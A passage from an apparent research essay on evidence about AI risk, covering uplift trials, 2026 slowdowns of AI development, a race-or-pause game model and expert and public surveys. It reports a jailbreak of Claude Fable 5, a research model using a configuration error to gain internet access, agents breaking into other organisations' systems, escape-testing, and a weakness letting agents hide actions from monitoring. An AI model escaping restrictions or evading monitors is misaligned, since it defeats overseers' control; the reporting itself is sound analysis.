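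Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and people with chatbots became somewhat less confident in them over the weeks.

The result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that chatbots made no difference. Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with chatbots got further on most steps, and combining all the tasks suggests that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

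Chatbots made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The chatbots often did even better alone, so the novices weren't getting all the help they could have. As people get better at using AI and AI gets better at guiding physical work, the protection that Hong and colleagues observed may weaken.

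Their trial is already out of date. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and no published trial has repeated it with the models of late 2026. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could recognise and correct a chatbot's mistakes. And some kinds of harm, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face, require only computers, not a laboratory.

### Systems that nobody has tested

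Results from AI trials usually describe systems that developers have already replaced. GPT-4o was about a year old when the Kenyan trial began and two years old when the results came out. A newer model might give clinicians better advice, but it might also be more persuasive when wrong. Demirer and colleagues show that software gains grew with each generation of tools, but they can't show whether the next generation will remove the human bottleneck or run into another.

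A trial also compares people who have AI with people who don't, while society around them stays much the same. This method can test AI on mammograms, but it can't show what would happen to wages, elections or people's sense of purpose if AI did most of the work, because the change would affect the comparison group too.

Rare disasters are even harder to test for. If none of 10,000 people in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. For a catastrophe that would affect everyone, researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison. They have to rely on other evidence, such as near misses and tests of what each new model can do.

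## What happened when AI development was slowed

Companies and governments have slowed parts of AI development several times, mostly in 2026. These slowdowns were short, and none involved every leading company at once. But since nobody can run a controlled trial of a pause, they are still the most direct evidence of what causes a slowdown, what people do with the time and how rivals react.

### The 2023 letter

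In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned that competition was tempting labs to cut corners on safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

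No leading laboratory stopped. Google announced in May that it was training its Gemini models, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. About a year passed before a rival released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4. The companies spent that year building the next generation, although from outside it might look like a pause.

Governments did more. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. At a British summit in early November, 28 countries signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test AI models. We can't tell how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming officials anyway. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

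### Anthropic withdraws a promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

AI development did not stop in this case, but the case shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise before it becomes hard to keep. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company with no lead achieves little by stopping alone.

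### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government forced the next halt. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations that defend software against attack. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered that no foreign national could use either model without an export licence, even inside the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

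Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought this was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but by its account the order gave no details of the government's concern.

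The suspension lasted 19 days. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models, and it began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

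OpenAI also faced limits while its rival Anthropic was offline. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the government asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 Sol model at first only to partners the administration had approved, and OpenAI did so. But critics cited in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) said the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

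In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcast host Liron Shapira, who wants AI paused, called the government's reasons "boneheaded" but welcomed the precedent. He thinks nobody can now claim that governments are unable to act. The order does show that a government can get a product withdrawn, but it is much weaker evidence that one could halt research, because it didn't stop Anthropic or anyone else from training new models.

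### Companies slow their own work

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI and Anthropic then held back some of their work.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first of OpenAI's pauses, and the company gave more details in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its summer measures in a post on 31 August. The table also includes the delay Anthropic announced in November.

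| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What the time was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Safety and stronger controls |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training | Alignment and security |
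| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Finding and fixing ways for AI agents to escape |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Dealing with the model's unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training | Security, alignment and monitoring |

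OpenAI's September pause is the best documented case. It came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws unknown to the company, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, so even a pause of less than two weeks was useful to people outside OpenAI.

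Outsiders can't confirm all of the improvement. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

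*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident led to Anthropic's November delay. The company moved technical staff to safety work and began setting up computing systems to make its models harder to steal, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

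Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

Rivals mostly kept developing AI. Anthropic and Google both released new models during the autumn. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence but didn't announce a matching halt. It is hard to tell whether any pause made a rival speed up, because rivals were already moving as fast as they could.

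### Washington and Beijing

After the summer's incidents, the American government relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord isn't legally enforceable and doesn't require anyone to slow down. The Associated Press reported that Trump also promised that day never to "stifle" AI.

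A few days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help each side tell an accident from an attack, but neither government agreed to slow its companies down. As far as the public record shows, neither has ordered a company to stop training a frontier model.

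### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. Most involve one of five mechanisms, and the cases so far provide some evidence about four of the five.

One danger of a pause is that the work may move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. The Fable case partly fits this pattern. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, anyone who wanted the disputed capability could have used Kimi K2.7 instead. The government also restored Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies before the public got Fable 5 back. But nobody has measured how much Chinese developers gained in those 19 days, and there is no evidence that research moved abroad. Critics quoted by Roussel and colleagues point to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion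 on the way to superintelligence. The plan is a reason to doubt that China would stop just because America did, but it isn't evidence that American restraint makes China go faster.

A pause, or an ignored call for one, can also make later warnings less credible. People may decide that a pause came too early and was pointless, or they may see no catastrophe after a call for one is ignored. The 2023 letter's call was ignored and no catastrophe followed, yet by 2026 many more people inside the industry wanted to slow down. Bostrom allows that a failed call for a pause might help, for instance by attracting money for safety work as a milder alternative. The new testing institutes may be an example. But the 2026 incidents probably changed more minds than the letter did, so a few years without such incidents might have discredited the letter's supporters.

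No long pause in AI development has yet turned out to be premature. The Fable order is the closest case. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, companies have less reason to trust the government's next warning. Anthropic's decision to drop its own promise also gives the public less reason to trust companies' promises to stop.

The third mechanism is a build-up of unused computing power. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, before people have had time to adapt to weaker systems. The pauses so far were too short to test this. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used for leading models grows 4.5-fold each year. If the supply of chips kept growing that fast during a pause, a company would have about 19% more computing power after six weeks and about 20 times as much after two years. Companies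 would probably buy fewer chips during a long pause, but they would still need some to run existing models for customers.

Enforcing a pause can also concentrate power. Bostrom worries that it might require a strong system of control and push society towards totalitarianism. In June the Commerce Department used a private letter to shut off a product that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosted an interview with Shapira, repeated a complaint that such regulation looks selective and almost vengeful. No public evidence shows that the earlier dispute caused the order, but a government with such broad discretion could use safety as an excuse to punish a company. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but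 it wants a law with a fair and transparent process. The case provides little evidence about the surveillance that a worldwide ban might require.

Finally, a short pause might become permanent. So far, every pause that has ended did so within weeks. But companies could end most of these pauses themselves, and the Commerce Department could end the Fable suspension with another letter. An international treaty with its own inspectors might be much harder to undo, and no country has tried one for AI.

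Bostrom also worries about rules that add burdens without making anyone safer. By Anthropic's account, the new Fable filter is a small example, since it makes ordinary programming harder while blocking a technique that gave attackers nothing new. OpenAI's September pause is a counterexample, because it led to real repairs. Bostrom also fears that a pause could cause a recession, but there is very little evidence for this. UNN notes that in the week before Anthropic announced its delay, its shares had already fallen below the $83 set at their public offering, so the announcement didn't cause the fall.

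### When rival states might both stop

Critics of a moratorium often say that each country would gain by racing whatever the other did. Roussel and colleagues answer with a game-theory model, which they published in May 2026 and which hasn't been through peer review. Two of them, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their game works as follows:

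1. Two states each choose to race or to pause. In the model, a state that pauses takes every precaution, so it develops superintelligence more slowly.
2. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
3. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. Both states then get −*C*, and *C* can be much larger than 1.
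4. Each state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is, whether it races and how uncertain the technology is.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. This falls below 0.5 when *C* is greater than about 1.6, so above that point each state would rather pause if the other does too.

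In general, a state whose rival is pausing should also pause if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Here *s* is the chance that a racing state's victory is safe (0.85), *B* measures the advantage of racing (1.5 in this example), and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the rival is racing, the condition becomes

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

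For evenly matched states, the second threshold is about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. The table applies the formulas to evenly matched states and to a case in which the leading state has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. The names of the outcomes come from Roussel and colleagues.

| Stable outcome | *C* when the states are evenly matched | *C* when one is far ahead |
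|---|---|---|
| Both race ("preemption") | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races ("subversion") | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both race or both pause ("trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause ("safe harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The laggard is harder to persuade to pause because it has more to gain by racing. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. Restraint is easier when the prize, *W*, is smaller. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can agree to pause once *C* reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has almost the same effect.

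These results depend heavily on the 15% risk. A government that put the risk at only 1%, but expected the same advantage from racing, would agree to a mutual pause only if *C* were at least 38. It might still put *C* above that if it took extinction seriously, but it would not if it pictured loss of control as an expensive accident.

The model also makes a pause look more attractive than a lasting ban would be. When both states pause, one of them still wins and builds superintelligence safely, so the leader gives up very little. Under the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, nobody would win for a long time. The pause in the model is therefore closer to a temporary slowdown such as Lifland's than to a ban. The model includes only two states, which choose once and have no inspectors to check on each other. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a stable pause less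 likely.

They think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing as people worry more about losing control of AI. The American government's behaviour in 2026 fits this only partly. It treated Fable 5 as dangerous enough to withdraw, but aimed its order at foreign users, which suggests it also cared about keeping an advantage over other countries. In the model, a pause becomes more likely as fear of losing control grows and less likely as the desire to win grows.

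## What experts and the public expect and want

Whether governments slow AI may depend on how much voters and experts fear losing control of it. Pollsters have asked about that fear, whether people expect to benefit from AI, and whether they want developers to slow down. One person's answers can seem to conflict. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

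### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It published the newest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face. They put the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

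In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median then doubled, which probably exaggerates the change because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if a few more people had answered 5%.

Many of these researchers are optimistic but still take the danger seriously. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

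The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026. Panellists gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025, using a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

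| Survey | What counted as a disaster | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
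| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | Outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, if nothing changes |

A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person alive. If a loss of that size counts as a "catastrophe", a headline about a 10% chance of catastrophe could refer to anything from an expensive cyberattack to human extinction.

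Experts also worry more about other harms than about extinction. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, though someone can worry more about deepfakes and still think extinction has a 10% chance.

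### Who expects to gain

In 2024, Pew Research Center put similar questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts, whom it found through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences. It published the comparison in April 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public. Pew also found that 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, while 43% of the public expected it to harm them.

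The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found a smaller gap in April and May 2026, when 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected a positive effect on the country over the same length of time. The two organisations recruited people differently and asked them about 20 months apart, so the higher public figure doesn't show that Americans have become more hopeful. Pew's polls suggest the opposite. According to The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, and the share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

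Experts may be optimistic because they earn their living from AI, or because they already liked it when they chose to work on it. Both probably matter, but they don't explain why superforecasters, most of whom don't work in AI, were the most optimistic group, at 69.8%. Experts are also pessimistic about some effects. About two thirds of both experts and the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

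People may also expect AI to affect them more favorably than it affects others. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that employees expected AI to raise employment at their own firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7%. Executives decide whom to hire, so their forecast is more worrying for workers, though both predicted changes are small.

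### Rich and poor countries

Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries surveyed between February and June 2026, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 55% in high-income countries expected fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 36% in middle-income countries. A median of 35% in high-income countries and 22% in middle-income countries expected a wider gap between rich and poor.

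Some of this difference arises because more people in middle-income countries were unsure about the effect on jobs (34%, compared with 22% in high-income countries). But among those who gave an opinion, roughly 71% in high-income countries and 55% in middle-income countries expected job losses, so most of the gap remains.

Differences in awareness may partly explain why people in poorer countries are more optimistic about AI. A median of 50% of people in high-income countries had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 27% in middle-income countries. In about half of the countries surveyed, people who had heard a lot were more likely to expect job losses, so hearing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people optimistic, even though experts are. People in poorer countries may also hope that AI will bring growth. GZERO Media (2026) mentions this explanation when describing a poll in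 which Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive and the United States and Canada the most negative. The explanation fits the pattern, but these polls can't show that hopes for growth cause the optimism.

Gallup's results look much more positive than Pew's. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In Pew's survey, a median of only 14% in high-income countries and 13% in middle-income countries were more excited than concerned. The wording of the questions could explain much of the gap. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and many do. Someone with mixed feelings might still report mostly positive ones to Gallup, especially if she likes using AI but worries about her job.

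### Whether people want AI slowed

AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. No majority favored slowing down, even though the median risk estimate was 10%. Researchers agreed much more on safety, with 72% wanting more research on it.

Opinion may have changed after the incidents of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October, and almost 40% said developers should slow work on the most advanced systems, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping,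 possibly based on the same survey. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Far more people signed the July pacing letter, but they chose to, so we can't use it to estimate what share of AI employees agree.

The public is more inclined to stop. On 13–15 September 2026, Public First surveyed over 2,000 people for Politico in each of six countries: Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 45% and 51% in each country agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that developers should pause, while between 31% and 40% wanted them to keep building more powerful models for the benefits. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Nearly half of these voters also thought their country shouldn't fall behind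 others in AI, even if staying ahead was risky, so some may want a pause only if other countries pause too.

Broader questions can draw much larger majorities. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI. Amodei would have agreed in 2023, when he thought a pause made little sense, and so would someone who wants a permanent ban. The result shows that few Americans want AI left alone, but not that most want a pause.

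### How far to trust the experts

Only 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, down from 15% in 2023. If the other 90% think differently, the true median could be far from the reported 10%. Grace, in *FAQ*, argues that the 2023 results are unlikely to be badly skewed. The invitation didn't mention risk, respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. But Grace runs the survey, and her checks don't measure the views of people who never opened it. O'Donovan and colleagues had an even lower response rate of 4%.

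Who is surveyed can make a huge difference to the results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same question, and their median answer was around 50%. Most people who attend such an event already find the subject important. Selection could also skew results in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few people from frontier companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

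Even specialists' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In 2024, respondents to an AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, and it is hard to see why that should take 56 years longer.

Reports can also misstate what a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The average expert said 23%, and the institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

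Experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would advance. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which experts gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR announced that a model had reached 3.1 hours. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

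This record doesn't show whether experts overestimate or underestimate the chance of extinction, because nobody can score that forecast. But the panel puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at about 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If experts keep underestimating the pace of progress, the 10% estimate deserves more attention.

### Break-even risks and consent

Under their assumptions, the timing models give the highest risk at which building AI would still be worthwhile. The table compares some of these values with the median and mean from AI Impacts' 2024 survey. The mean is better for expected-value calculations if every researcher's guess should get equal weight.

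| Model | Highest acceptable risk | Median of 10% | Mean of 18.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: build now or never, with 1,400 years of life after success | 97% | Below | Below |
| Bostrom: build now or never, with 20 extra years of life | 33% | Below | Below |
| Bostrom: people can wait, and the risk falls by 10% a year | 19% | Below | Just below |
| The same, with more realistic death rates | 8% to 11% | About equal | Above |
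| Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate, *γ* = 2 | 29% | Below | Below |
| Jones: 10% growth but no fall in the death rate, *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | Above | Above |

Researchers' estimates support building if AI greatly extends life and the only alternative is never to build it. They support waiting if safety work is making good progress and most people can live long enough to benefit later. The comparison is loose because researchers estimated the risk from all future AI, including outcomes in which people lose power but survive, while the models require the chance that one launch on a particular date kills everyone.

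A risk can be well below break-even without people consenting to it, because break-even depends only on whether they would gain on average, by a measure such as years of life. A woman might reasonably refuse a gamble with good odds of a longer life because she cares more about seeing her daughter's wedding next month.

In the models, older people gain the most from an early launch, yet Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) finds that adults aged 50 and over are more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. Pew asked about AI in daily life, though, and someone who dislikes chatbots might still want AI to help cure cancer.

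Häggström's standard was informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Support was far short of that in Politico's poll, where no more than 40% in any of the six countries wanted developers to keep building more powerful models. The polls can't establish informed refusal either, because a median of 28% in middle-income countries had heard nothing about AI, and Pew's 37 countries don't include China. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept, say, a 10% risk of extinction for a good chance of living to 150.

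A long pause would lack this kind of consent too, since support for one barely reached half in any of the six countries, and some people who would die waiting for cures would object. Supporters of a pause can reply that building superintelligence exposes people to a new danger, while waiting leaves them with dangers they already face. Many people think this difference matters morally, but a strict consequentialist would count deaths from new and existing dangers equally.
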